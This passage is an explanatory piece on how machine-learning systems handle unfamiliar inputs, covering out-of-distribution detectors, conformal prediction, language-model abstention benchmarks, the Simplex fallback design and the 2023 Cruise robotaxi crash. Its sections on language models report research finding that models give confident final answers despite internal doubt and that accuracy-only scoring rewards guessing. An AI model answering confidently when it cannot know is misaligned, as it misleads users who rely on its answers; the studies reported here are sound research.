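The theorem doesn't apply directly to photographs, because pixel values have a maximum, so a picture can't be scaled up without limit. Hein and colleagues therefore also tested random noise, scaling it up until the network was 99.9% confident of some class. For a network trained on handwritten digits, the median scaling factor was only 1.5. When they cut the values back to the range of a valid picture, the network was still more than 95% confident on 98.7% of these noise images. For three other networks, that share was above 99%.

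Some other designs avoid the problem. In a radial basis function network, the scores depend on distance to the training examples and fade to zero far from them, so confidence falls towards $1/K$, an even split between the $K$ classes.

### Four ways to detect an unfamiliar input

A detector computes a number for each input and raises an alarm when the number crosses a threshold. Developers can set the threshold using only familiar inputs, for example so that 5% of them raise an alarm.

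The simplest detector raises an alarm when the *highest class probability*, $\max_k p_k(x)$, is low. It needs almost no extra computation because the classifier already computes the probabilities. Hein and colleagues tested it on a network trained on CIFAR-10, the collection of tiny pictures mentioned earlier. Average confidence was 95% on the network's own test images and 80% on photographs of house numbers, but the two ranges overlapped so much that the detector missed most of the unfamiliar images. The table gives the percentage of unfamiliar images that raised an alarm when the threshold let 95% of familiar images pass. The right-hand column is for a second network, which the researchers also trained to spread its probability evenly over the classes when it received noise.

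| Unfamiliar images | Ordinary training | Noise training added |
|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 21.7 | 88.2 |
| Other kinds of object (CIFAR-100) | 28.5 | 28.9 |
| Classrooms | 33.3 | 32.3 |
| Random noise | 18.2 | 100.0 |

The extra training made the network much better at detecting noise and house numbers, while its accuracy on familiar images stayed about the same. It made almost no difference to detecting objects and classrooms, which look more like the training images. Testing only on noise would therefore have made the detector look perfect.

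The *energy score* uses something that the softmax throws away, the overall level of the scores:

$$E(x)=-\log\sum_{r=1}^{K}e^{f_r(x)}.$$

Scores of 12 and 4 give the same probabilities as scores of 6 and −2, but the first pair has an energy of about −12 and the second about −6. If unfamiliar inputs tend to produce lower scores, their energy will be higher, and a threshold on energy will catch cases that a threshold on the highest probability misses. The energy threshold fails on unfamiliar inputs that produce high scores. Along the rays in Hein's theorem, whenever the largest score has a positive slope, it grows without limit and the energy falls without limit, so the detector rates the input as extremely familiar.

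A third method measures *distance in feature space*. Before a network computes its scores, it reduces the input to a list of numbers called features, $h(x)$. The developer records the average features $\mu_k$ of each class in the training data and a matrix $\Sigma$ that describes how the features usually vary. The detector then computes the distance to the nearest class:

$$d(x)=\min_k\sqrt{(h(x)-\mu_k)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(h(x)-\mu_k)}.$$

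The *Mahalanobis distance* is an ordinary distance with each direction measured in units of its usual spread. It can miss unfamiliar inputs because training shapes the features for the original task and may discard whatever makes a new input unusual. For example, a network that recognises cows by the grass around them will place a horse in a meadow close to the cows.

The fourth method trains several networks from different random seeds and looks for *disagreement*. If network $m$ out of $M$ gives the probabilities $p_m$, and $\bar p$ is their average, one common measure is

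$$H(\bar p)-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}H(p_m),\qquad H(p)=-\sum_k p_k\log p_k.$$

The disagreement among the networks is zero when they all give the same probabilities and high when each is confident of a different answer. Measuring it takes several times as much computing as running one network, and the method fails when the networks make the same mistake, which they often do because they learned from the same examples. Two of D'Amour and colleagues' copies of ResNet-50 disagreed about three times as often on ObjectNet as on ordinary images, so disagreement does indicate unfamiliar conditions. But they still agreed on 49% of ObjectNet images, and since each copy was right on only about 26%, they must have given the same wrong answer on at least 23%.

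All four methods try to draw a boundary around familiar inputs using only familiar examples. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and Liu (2024) studied when this is possible. They treated a problem as learnable if a single procedure, given enough examples, gets close to the best attainable result for every distribution under consideration. They found a condition that any learnable detection problem must meet, and used it to prove that in several settings no procedure can succeed. For example, someone with photographs of cats and dogs doesn't know whether the unfamiliar inputs will be lorries or wolves. A loose boundary around the dogs keeps out lorries but lets in wolves, and one tight enough to keep out wolves also rejects many unusual dogs. The training photographs are the same in both cases, so they can't show which boundary is better.

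Fang and colleagues add that some conditions of their impossibility theorems may not hold in practice. In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) found that several of the negative results become positive under a weaker definition of learning (*non-uniform* learnability), which doesn't require the same number of examples to be enough for every problem. But a developer may still have no way to know how many examples a particular problem needs. A claim that a detector "catches 95% of unfamiliar inputs" is therefore incomplete without a description of those inputs.

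### The false-alarm calculation

Even a good detector raises mostly false alarms when unfamiliar inputs are rare. Suppose that 1 input in 1,000 is unfamiliar and that a detector catches 95% of these, with false alarms on 5% of familiar inputs. Out of a million inputs, 1,000 are unfamiliar and 950 of them raise an alarm. The other 999,000 are familiar, and 49,950 of them also raise an alarm. The share of alarms that are right is

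$$\frac{950}{950+49{,}950}\approx 1.9\%.$$

Hein's ordinary CIFAR-10 network, with house numbers as the unfamiliar inputs, would produce 217 true alarms and the same 49,950 false ones, so about 0.4% of the alarms would be correct. For half of the alarms to be correct when 95% of unfamiliar inputs are detected, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.1%.

Whether it is acceptable for only 2% of alarms to be correct depends on what each alarm triggers. Many false alarms are tolerable if each one only makes a car slow slightly for a second, but if every alarm sends a request to a person, the requests will overwhelm the staff. Engineers can reduce the number of false alarms by requiring several alarms in a row. Requiring three would leave about 857 true alarms and 125 false ones if the checks were independent. But three consecutive video frames of the same street are nearly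 identical, so a shadow that causes a false alarm in one frame will probably cause one in all three.

The same detector is much more useful in a flood. If 10% of inputs are unfamiliar, a million inputs produce 95,000 true alarms and 45,000 false ones, so about 68% of alarms are right. But staff who have learned on ordinary days that alarms are almost always wrong may dismiss these too.

A system can handle an unfamiliar input correctly, and it can also make errors on familiar ones. In the flood calculation at the start, the system erred in 30% of rare situations and 0.1% of ordinary ones. On an ordinary day, it would make about 300 errors in rare situations and 1,000 in ordinary ones per million inputs, so even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs could prevent less than a quarter of the errors. During the flood, the detector could prevent about 97% of them. An operator who wants fewer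 everyday errors needs a better-calibrated system more than a better detector.

### Monitoring batches for drift

When conditions change for many inputs at once, an operator can detect the change, called *drift*, without knowing which individual inputs are unfamiliar. Suppose the operator counts alarms from the detector above in batches of 10,000 inputs. On ordinary days, we expect about 509 alarms per batch, with a standard deviation of about 22 if the inputs are independent. If the unfamiliar share rises from 0.1% to 2%, the expected number rises to 680, nearly eight standard deviations higher. Each alarm still has only about a 28% chance of being right, but the change in the batch is unmistakable.

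Operators can apply the same idea to other quantities, such as image brightness, patients' ages or the share of inputs that the system puts in each class. A common test compares the cumulative distribution of the quantity in a reference period, $F_{\text{ref}}$, with that in the new batch, $F_{\text{new}}$, and uses the largest gap between them:

$$D=\max_z\,\lvert F_{\text{ref}}(z)-F_{\text{new}}(z)\rvert.$$

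Even a simple count can help. A daily count of sepsis alerts would have revealed the jump that came with COVID-19 without anyone checking individual records. It wouldn't have shown whether patients were sicker or the program had become less accurate.

A batch also takes time to fill. At ten images a second, 10,000 images take about 17 minutes, which is too long for a car approaching deep water. A fleet can fill a batch sooner by pooling its images, but images of one flooded street may go unnoticed among thousands of images of dry streets. Because neighbouring frames resemble each other, batches also vary more than the calculation suggests. Some changes, such as nightfall, are harmless and happen every day. Concept shift may not appear in the inputs at all, so someone has to keep checking a sample of the system's answers against the truth to find it.

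### Conformal prediction

The detectors above don't guarantee how often the system will be right. *Conformal prediction* adds such a guarantee by having the system return a set of possible answers, $C(x)$, that is larger when the system is less certain. The usual version works as follows.

1. The developer sets aside $n$ examples with known answers that took no part in the training.
2. For each one, the developer computes a score that is high when the answer fits the system's prediction badly, such as one minus the probability that the system gave the correct class.
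3. The developer picks a tolerated failure rate $\alpha$, sorts the scores and takes number $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$, counted from the smallest, as the threshold.
4. For a new input, the system returns every answer whose score is at or below the threshold.

With 999 examples and $\alpha=0.1$, the threshold is the 900th smallest score. If that score is 0.7, the set contains every class with a probability of at least 30%. A hospital program could then report the diagnosis if the set contains only one and refer the patient to a doctor if it contains several.

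The guarantee is

$$P\big(Y\in C(X)\big)\ge 1-\alpha.$$

The guarantee holds even if the underlying model is poor, though the sets will then be large. The proof assumes only *exchangeability*, meaning that the 999 old cases and the new one are equally likely to have come in any order. The new case's score is then equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, so it falls within the first 900 with a probability of at least 90%. The assumption holds for independent draws from one distribution and fails when, for example, the old cases are summer images and the new one is a winter image.

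The guarantee that the sets contain the right answer 90% of the time is also only an average. If 0.1% of inputs come from floods and the sets never contain the right answer for those, the overall rate can still be 90%, with 90.1% on ordinary inputs. If floods become 10% of inputs, the overall rate falls to about 81%, but the system continues to report sets built for 90%.

For covariate shift, *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) showed how to restore the guarantee with the weights $\beta(x)$ from the first section, which are larger for inputs that are more common in use than in training. Each set-aside score counts in proportion to its weight. The new input gets a share too,

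$$\frac{\beta(x)}{\beta(x)+\sum_{i=1}^{n}\beta(x_i)},$$

which the method places at an infinitely bad score, because the new answer is unknown. If this share exceeds $\alpha$, the threshold becomes infinite and the set contains every possible answer. The method in effect abstains on inputs that the old data barely covers.

Reweighting also reduces the effective sample size. In the earlier snow example, about ten of 999 set-aside images would show snow, each with a weight of 10, while the others would each have a weight of about 0.91. A standard formula, $(\sum\beta)^2/\sum\beta^2$, gives an effective sample size of about 550. *Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift* (2024) points out that, as a result, the success rate actually achieved varies more from one set of examples to another.

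Reweighting can't help if the training data contained no snow. *JAWS* (2022) requires the distribution in use to be "absolutely continuous" with respect to the training distribution, which means that anything that can happen in use must have been possible in training. Without examples from snow, the data contain no evidence of how badly the system's predictions fit there, so the only set of answers with a guarantee is the set of all possible answers, which always includes the right one but is too broad to be useful.

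Even where the condition holds, developers need to know the weights. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), a textbook, assumes a known ratio between the two distributions. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) uses the same ratio in its method for covariate shift, despite its title. Developers can estimate the ratio from a sample of the new inputs, which they may have for a new hospital or city but will seldom have at the start of a flood.

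### Language models and unanswerable questions

A language model can decline a question without a list of classes, by answering "I don't know", asking for more information or pointing out a mistake in the question. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models do this when they should. In its example, a user whose dog has been prescribed 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram asks how much to give, without mentioning the dog's weight.

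The benchmark combines 20 datasets containing answerable questions and more than 35,000 unanswerable ones. Some of the unanswerable questions leave out a necessary fact or rest on a false premise, while others have no known answer, depend on opinion or concern events after the model's training. For mathematics and science, the researchers took exam problems and deleted everything before the final question. Another language model classified each response as an abstention or not, matching human labels 88% of the time. The main measure was *recall*, the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstained.

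Recall ranged from nearly perfect on a set of questions with unknown answers to almost zero on a set of medical dialogues. Model size made almost no difference, even between the 8-billion and 405-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 3.1. Training for step-by-step reasoning made abstention worse. Two reasoning models abstained 24% less on average than the ordinary models they were based on, although they were more accurate on answerable problems. Letting one of them reason at greater length raised its accuracy further but left abstention the same or worse.

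The models often expressed doubt in their reasoning text but still gave a definite final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models have internal information about whether a problem is solvable but don't use it to abstain. This suggests that at least part of the failure is in how the models respond, not in what they detect, as with the flooded road. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the training reward is the cause. In one series of models they tested at each stage of training, abstention fell after the stage that rewarded answers a program could verify as correct. They also found that instructions describing when to abstain helped considerably, though they doubt this fixes the underlying weakness.

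The models in that study date from 2024 and early 2025, but later tests have found similar behaviour. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) again found that reasoning models, compared with their ordinary versions, did relatively worse at abstaining than at answering. The reasoning models also wrote at least as much on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) gave six leading models 6,069 pictures with instructions for a robot. The models abstained 41.3% of the time when the object in the instruction was missing from the picture, and 2.6% of the time when the instruction was ambiguous, such as "the cup" when the picture showed several cups. Higher reasoning settings reduced abstention in OpenAI's GPT 5.4.

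Users can't rely on a model's wording as a warning. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75.3% of wrong answers contained no hedge such as "probably". Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones (64% versus 40%), but hedging was only slightly better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.56, where 0.5 is chance. When a question didn't make clear what it referred to, the models that answered usually picked a meaning without saying so. Only 27 of 471 such answers stated the assumption or mentioned that something was missing.

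An unanswerable question isn't necessarily an unfamiliar one. People often leave out a detail needed for the answer, such as a dog's weight, and a question about a rare disease may have a well-established answer. *PhantomBench* (2026) connects the two by asking models about concepts that don't exist, and reports that their behaviour on these reliably predicts their behaviour on rare real ones. This helps testers, who can invent as many concepts as they like but may struggle to find rare facts that they are sure a model has hardly seen.

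### Scoring that rewards guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) attributes confident falsehoods, or *hallucinations*, partly to facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. In the initial stage of training, a model learns to imitate a large body of text. If 20% of the birthdays in that text appear exactly once, the paper predicts that the model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who used the share of observations seen exactly once to estimate the chance that the next observation would be new. When many birthdays appear only once, many others are missing from the text, and a model that imitates confident statements about birthdays will produce them for those people too.

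Later training could teach the model to abstain, but most tests discourage this. Suppose a correct answer earns one point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing. A guess with probability $p$ of being right has an expected score of $p$, so guessing beats abstaining whenever $p$ is above zero. Of the ten popular benchmarks that the researchers examined, nine scored answers this way, and the tenth gave at most partial credit for admitting uncertainty. Developers use such scores to choose among models, so they end up with models that guess.

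The proposed remedy is to state a confidence target $t$ in the question and deduct $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. The expected score of a guess is then

$$p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}=\frac{p-t}{1-t},$$

which is positive only if $p$ exceeds $t$. With a target of 75%, a mistake costs three points, and with 90% it costs nine.

The same researchers, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), tested the argument on newer models in a *Nature* paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. They asked four leading models 4,326 short factual questions, then added a simple check in which each model answered twice and abstained if its answers were inconsistent. This is a version of the disagreement detector that uses one model instead of several. The table shows the results in per cent when the questions didn't mention scoring. The shares of wrong answers are calculated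 by subtraction from the published scores.

| Model | Correct | Correct with check | Wrong | Wrong with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 61 | 28 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 42 | 44 | 14 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 36 | 47 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 34 | 30 | 20 |

For every hundred questions, the check removed about 30 of GPT-5's wrong answers and seven of its correct ones. Most users would probably welcome that, but GPT-5 would drop from 49 to 42 on a leaderboard that counts only correct answers. When the researchers stated a one-point penalty in the question, the check improved every model's score.

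They also found that stating the penalty didn't make the models careful enough. The models abstained more as the penalty rose, but with a penalty of three or nine points, all four scored below zero without the check, which is worse than they would have done by answering "I don't know" to every question.

This is good evidence that accuracy scores discourage a useful safeguard, but weaker evidence that they caused the guessing, because the experiment changed the questions and not the training. The researchers also acknowledge that people rarely state a confidence target when they ask a question, so a model that behaves well when told the penalty may still guess otherwise.

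### Rival explanations and newer training methods

*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) lists two other explanations for hallucination alongside the scoring argument. One is a mathematical proof that no language model can agree with the truth on every possible input. The other is that models are trained on human ratings, and raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* rejects the claim that hallucinations are inevitable, because a model can abstain. The two sides are partly talking about different things. A model that must answer everything will sometimes be wrong, but a program can avoid errors by looking up a few stored facts and replying "I don't know" to everything else. The hard part is abstaining on the right questions while still answering most of the others.

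Some evidence suggests that judging when to decline a question is a separate skill from answering accurately. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that more accurate models were not necessarily better calibrated, and that a model with only 4 billion parameters could match leading models in calibration. The paper notes that calibration may be easier for a small model. A model that can't read Maori can decline any question in that language, while a model that reads a little has to judge whether it can answer.

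Several groups now train models to abstain by rewarding correct answers, penalising wrong ones and giving "I don't know" a score in between. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) argues that this fixes a single tolerance for risk, although a user who wants quiz ideas and one who wants a drug dose need different confidence thresholds. In an earlier attempt to train models on stated confidence targets, the models behaved the same way whatever the target. The paper proposes a method that lets a model use the target in the prompt to decide whether to answer.

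Tests of models trained to decline have to count unnecessary refusals as well as missed ones. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) evaluates a model trained to answer "I don't know" on 8,220 prompts from AbstentionBench, of which 44.7% are unanswerable. A model that refused every prompt would have perfect recall, but more than half of its refusals would be wrong.

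## What a machine should do when it cannot continue

Declining to answer is usually safe for a language model, because the user can ask someone else. A car traveling at 60 mph has no equivalent option, because it keeps moving even when its software can't determine what to do.

Engineers call a machine *fail-safe* if it responds to a failure by going into a harmless state, usually stopped, and *fail-operational* if it keeps working with reduced capability. A machine can be fail-safe only if its task has a harmless state that the machine can still reach when damaged. A lift can lock its brakes between floors, and a factory robot can cut power to its arm. An airliner in flight and a ventilator breathing for a patient cannot stop harmlessly, so both need backups that keep working until the plane has landed or a nurse has stepped in.

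A car can stop safely on a quiet street, but stopping on a railway crossing is dangerous, so it needs enough remaining capability to choose where it stops. Cruise (2024), a robotaxi company then controlled by General Motors, described an ordered set of five "degraded states" in a filing with California's Public Utilities Commission.

| State | What still works | What the car does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Everything, apart from a minor fault | Finishes its shift |
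| 2 | Driving, with a tolerable fault in a safety system | Completes the trip, under stricter limits if necessary, and goes in for repair |
| 3 | Driving, but a fault puts it at risk | Pulls over at the side of the road |
| 4 | Only the backup driving system | Slows gradually while steering away from places such as intersections |
| 5 | None of the main driving functions | Stops quickly in its lane |

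The car that has lost the most capability stops in the most exposed place. The fallbacks are also triggered only by malfunctions that the car's self-checks can detect. If a working camera films a scene that the software misreads, no fallback is triggered.

### The minimal risk condition

SAE J3016 uses the term *minimal risk condition* for the state a car should reach when it can't or shouldn't finish its trip. Koopman (2024) warns in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that the name is misleading. The term means only a "stable stopped" condition that reduces the risk of a crash, which need not be the least risky option available.

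J3016 sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5, and the top three differ in their fallback duties. At level 3, the system drives within the conditions it was designed for, called its operational design domain, but can prompt a person in the car to take over and either drive on or stop. This assumes that someone who has not been driving can take over at short notice. At level 4, the system has to reach a minimal risk condition by itself, even if every passenger is asleep. Waymo's driverless taxis are at this level. A level 5 system has the same duty but no limits on where it can drive, so it never has to stop because it has reached the edge of its operational design domain, though it still needs a fallback for a broken sensor.

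### The Simplex architecture

A fallback has to start in time and be more dependable than the system it replaces. Lui Sha proposed a design with both properties, the *Simplex architecture*, in his 2001 paper *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. Crenshaw (2008) describes it as a way to combine two algorithms so that a system has the safety of one and the features of the other.

*Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Illinois, divides the design into a complex high-performance subsystem, a simple fallback subsystem, and the logic that checks for safety and switches between them.

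1. Before the machine runs, engineers define which of its states are safe, for example those in which a car isn't touching anything.
2. They build a simple controller, such as one that only brakes, and find its *recovery region* $R$. This is a set of safe states within which they can prove that the simple controller will keep the machine.
3. While the machine runs, the complex controller proposes a command.
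4. The monitor calculates every state that the machine could be in by the next check if it carried out the command. If all of them lie in $R$, the machine carries it out.
5. If any of them lies outside $R$, the switch gives control to the simple controller. The machine is still inside $R$ at that moment, so the simple controller can still recover.

If the machine starts in $R$, each step keeps it there, so it never leaves. The proof requires no assumption about the complex controller, so the controller could be a neural network that nobody knows how to verify.

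Sorting a list is an ideal case. A fast, unreliable program sorts the list, and a checker checks that the result is in order and contains the same items. If the check fails, a slow, verified program sorts the list instead, so the final result is correct whatever mistakes the fast program makes.

An alternative is to build several complex controllers and let the majority decide. Foo, in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a presentation of Sha's paper, explains that splitting the effort in this way can raise or lower reliability, and that what matters more is a simple, reliable core. A small model with invented numbers shows why. Suppose that a program with failure rate $\lambda$ survives a mission of length $t$ with probability $e^{-\lambda t}$, and that $\lambda$ is proportional to the program's complexity divided by the effort spent on it. One complex controller that uses the whole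 budget survives 90% of missions. With a third of the budget, its failure rate triples, and it survives $0.9^3\approx 73\%$. If three such controllers fail independently, a majority of them survives

$$3(0.729)^2-2(0.729)^3\approx 82\%$$

of missions, which is worse than the single controller. Now suppose that engineers spend a third of the budget on a simple controller, monitor and switch with a tenth of the complexity. This core survives $0.9^{0.3}\approx 97\%$ of missions, and the machine stays safe in all of those even if the complex controller fails.

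### A braking example

For a car approaching an obstacle, the recovery region has a simple formula. If the car is travelling at speed $v$, takes a time $t$ to start braking and then decelerates at a rate $a$, it needs a distance of

$$d=vt+\frac{v^2}{2a}$$

to stop. At 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with a delay of half a second and a deceleration of 6 m/s², this comes to $10+33.3=43.3$ metres. The switch has to happen before the remaining distance falls below $d$.

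The monitor has to switch a little earlier than this, because the car keeps moving between checks. Suppose it checks ten times a second and the complex controller could accelerate at 3 m/s² in the meantime. By the next check, the car could have travelled 2 metres and reached 20.3 m/s, and it would then need 44.5 metres to stop. The monitor therefore has to switch at about 46.5 metres. If it waited until 30 metres, the car would hit the obstacle at about 45 km/h, even if the brake controller worked perfectly.

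The guarantee depends on the numbers engineers put into the formula. On a wet road where the car can decelerate at only 3 m/s², it needs 76.7 metres to stop. A monitor designed for dry roads would switch at 46.5 metres, and the car would hit the obstacle at about 48 km/h. Engineers can avoid this by assuming the worst road surface, but the car will then brake earlier than necessary on dry roads.

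The guarantee also assumes the measured distance is correct. If the measurement can be wrong by up to three metres, adding three metres to the threshold is enough. But if the sensors miss the obstacle altogether, the monitor calculates as if the road were clear and never switches to the simple controller. The car then hits the obstacle without braking, even though the simple controller's proof is still valid.

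A separate sensor that measures only the distance to the nearest solid object can reduce this risk. It would have been little help with Waymo's closed freeway lanes, where the way ahead may be clear and the car has to understand cones and signs to recognise the danger. A monitor that could recognise a closure would need software nearly as complex as the software it checks. Simplex therefore works best where people can define "safe" by a few quantities that sensors measure reliably.

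### The Cruise crash of 2 October 2023

Cruise's filing also contains two reports that the company commissioned on a crash in San Francisco, one from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and one from the engineering consultancy Exponent. Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the crash.

At about 9:29 pm, an empty Cruise robotaxi and a human-driven Nissan set off side by side from a traffic light. A woman was crossing the road ahead against the pedestrian signal. She crossed the robotaxi's lane and paused in the Nissan's, where the Nissan hit her at about 21.7 mph. The impact threw her in front of the robotaxi, and the Nissan's driver fled. The table gives Exponent's times in seconds from the moment the robotaxi hit her.

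| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the woman; the robotaxi is travelling at 17.6 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, about 6.5 metres ahead |
| −0.3 | The software classifies her correctly for the last time |
| −0.25 | It detects that something occupies the space ahead and starts to brake and steer |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 | It comes to a stop |
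| 1.83 | It starts moving again to pull over |
| 5.8 | A mismatch between its wheel speeds triggers a degraded state |
| 8.8 | It stops for good |

Exponent calculated that the robotaxi could have avoided her only if it had begun to brake at least 0.78 seconds before contact. Koopman argues that it therefore had time to stop, but because she had just landed, that is true only if it reacted instantly. His point about the earlier warning signs is stronger. The software was tracking both the woman and the Nissan, and its predicted paths for them were consistent with a collision, but it checked only whether either would get in the robotaxi's way. Exponent says that the robotaxi might have hit her even if it had reacted to the Nissan's collision. That seems inconsistent with Exponent's own figures, since reacting at that moment would have left about two seconds to spare.

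Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023) explains that after the impact, the software chose its fallback, pulling over or staying put, based on who or what was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. It took the location of the impact from where it had last tracked the object. Just before contact, the laser sensors (lidar) had a view of little more than the woman's raised leg, and the tracking data put her beside the car. The software therefore recorded a side impact, which called for pulling over into the outermost lane. A frontal impact would have led to an emergency stop.

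The car was already in the outermost lane, but its stored map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software did not accept the position as a place to stop. The car dragged the woman about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph. Her feet and lower legs were visible to a side camera throughout, but the software detected her legs only briefly and never classified or tracked them. Koopman notes that the car might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet.

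### Whether the fallback failed because it shared the car's perception

The usual lesson from this crash is that a fallback can rely on the same perception that has just failed. If a main system makes a dangerous error once in 10,000 trips and an independent fallback fails once in 1,000 times that it is needed (both figures invented), the two fail together once in ten million trips. But if 20% of the main system's errors also mislead the fallback, the rate is

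$$0.0001\times(0.2+0.8\times 0.001)\approx 0.00002,$$

or one in 50,000 trips, about 200 times as often.

Exponent's findings largely support this lesson. The poor tracking that delayed the braking also gave the fallback the wrong location. The software also failed to recognise the woman as a pedestrian, but this didn't affect the fallback, because the software treated anything the car hit that wasn't a vehicle as a possible person.

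With a correct map, the car would probably have stayed where it was even after misjudging the impact, because it was already in an acceptable place. Independence therefore has to cover stored data as well as sensors. A comparison of wheel speeds, which used neither the cameras nor the map, ended the dragging. This check was crude and meant to detect mechanical trouble, but it worked because the earlier mistake did not affect it.

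The choice of manoeuvre was a separate problem. Pulling over requires steering, a map and a view of the surroundings, while staying put requires only the brakes. In Simplex terms, Cruise's software replaced one complex behaviour with another when it had little reliable information. It could have used the rule from the closed-lane example, that a car should refrain from an action if $pC>A$. If dragging a person is 1,000 times as bad as blocking a lane for a while, the car should stay put whenever the chance that someone is trapped exceeds 0.1%. The chance was surely higher than that after the car hit an object that the software already treated as a possible person.

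Koopman argues that the car should not have moved without approval from a remote worker. Cruise's remote staff connected within about five seconds of the impact, but the car had started moving again a twentieth of a second after it stopped. Exponent likewise concluded that an attentive human driver would have known something had happened and investigated before driving on.

California's DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October 2023, and the company paused its whole driverless fleet two days later. In November it recalled the software in 950 vehicles. Cruise said the car would have remained stationary with the new version. According to Koopman, the company later dismissed many of its leaders and cut 24% of its workforce.

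Much of the penalty was for how the company reported the crash. The law firm Quinn Emanuel found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before Cruise met regulators on 3 October. Staff did not mention the dragging to regulators but tried to play a video that showed it, and connection problems interrupted the video in three of the meetings. The firm found no evidence of intent to mislead. Cruise later admitted to giving NHTSA a false report that omitted the dragging, and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine under a three-year deferred prosecution agreement, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California).

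### Stopped cars and emergency crews

A rule of always stopping and staying put would have prevented the dragging, but it causes other problems. San Francisco (2023) described them when it asked the state to reconsider Waymo's permit for paid driverless rides. The city logged almost 600 incidents involving driverless cars between June 2022 and June 2023, including unexpected stops and erratic driving. By 7 August 2023, its Fire Department had 55 written reports of driverless cars interfering with emergency work.

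Some of the cars had blocked the entrance to a fire station, so another crew had to respond from farther away. Others had stopped in the path of fire engines, which had to reverse or go around the block. *CPUC Status Conference* (Nicholson, Luttropp and colleagues, 2023), the city's presentation to the state regulator, separates these stops from driving errors such as entering an emergency scene or nearly hitting firefighters and their equipment. Stopping therefore caused only some of the 55 reports, and the city does not give the share.

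The records are also limited because San Francisco was contesting the permits and relied on what the public and its own staff happened to report. The companies did not disclose how many stops had impeded emergency crews. Nobody can calculate a rate per trip from these figures or compare it with how often human drivers block a fire engine. The records are still good evidence that a "stable stopped" car can be in a dangerous place.

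How long a stopped car stays in place also matters. Waymo reported 58 cases in which its staff had to retrieve a car, with an average response time of 10 minutes. The city could not tell whether Waymo counted from when the car stopped or from when it decided to send someone. Fire Chief Jeanine Nicholson said that some cars had interfered with emergency scenes for 30 minutes, and that a fire can double in size in one minute. If the chance that an emergency vehicle needs a particular lane is 1 in 1,000 each minute (an invented figure), a 10-minute stop has about a 1% chance of blocking one, and a 30-minute stop about 3%.

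A better fallback therefore has two stages. The car first stops and stays put, which requires the least information. It then moves out of the way once something other than its original perception, such as another kind of sensor or remote assistance, confirms that moving is safe. The second stage has to happen quickly so that the stopped car doesn't become an obstruction.

### Rules for automated vehicles in late 2026

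On 24 June 2026, the United Nations' forum for vehicle regulations adopted its first global rules for fully automated driving, a Global Technical Regulation and a UN Regulation with similar aims. Both start from the manufacturer's evidence. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's note on the draft technical regulation, explains that the regulation relies on a *safety case*, a structured argument that the vehicle is safe enough, instead of a single performance threshold. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), this argument must show that the system can safely perform the entire driving task. WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) adds that the system must perform at least as well as a competent human driver.

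For a driverless car, the safety case has to cover the fallback, since nobody on board can take over. A safety case lets a manufacturer argue for different responses in different situations, which is useful because both moving and stopping can be wrong. But the argument can omit a situation nobody thought of. Cruise told investigators it had needed about three weeks to review how its car might respond in comparable circumstances, because they were so rare. An assessor could still ask which sensors and stored data any fallback shares with the system it replaces.

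Press reports disagree about when the rules take effect. WAM expected them to enter into force in roughly a month, while The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) gives January 2027. The dates may refer to different instruments, because a new UN Regulation normally takes about six months to enter into force. If so, the UN Regulation is not yet in force in late 2026. The fallback requirements in this regulation, number 185 according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), changed shortly before it was adopted. Countries that support the Global Technical Regulation still have to write it into their own law.

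China is preparing mandatory standards for levels 3 and 4. Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) reported on 26 June that the government was speeding up the work, while *Erste globale Automatisierte-Fahrregelung verabschiedet* (2026), published the same day on a Chinese state news site, said the standard had been drafted and was awaiting approval.

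Older rules prescribe the fallback more directly. UN Regulation 157, in force since 2021, covers level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways. If the driver ignores a request to take over, the car must normally wait at least ten seconds, then begin a "minimum risk manoeuvre", slowing to a stop with its hazard lights on. A prescribed manoeuvre is easy to test, but regulators have to choose the right one in advance.

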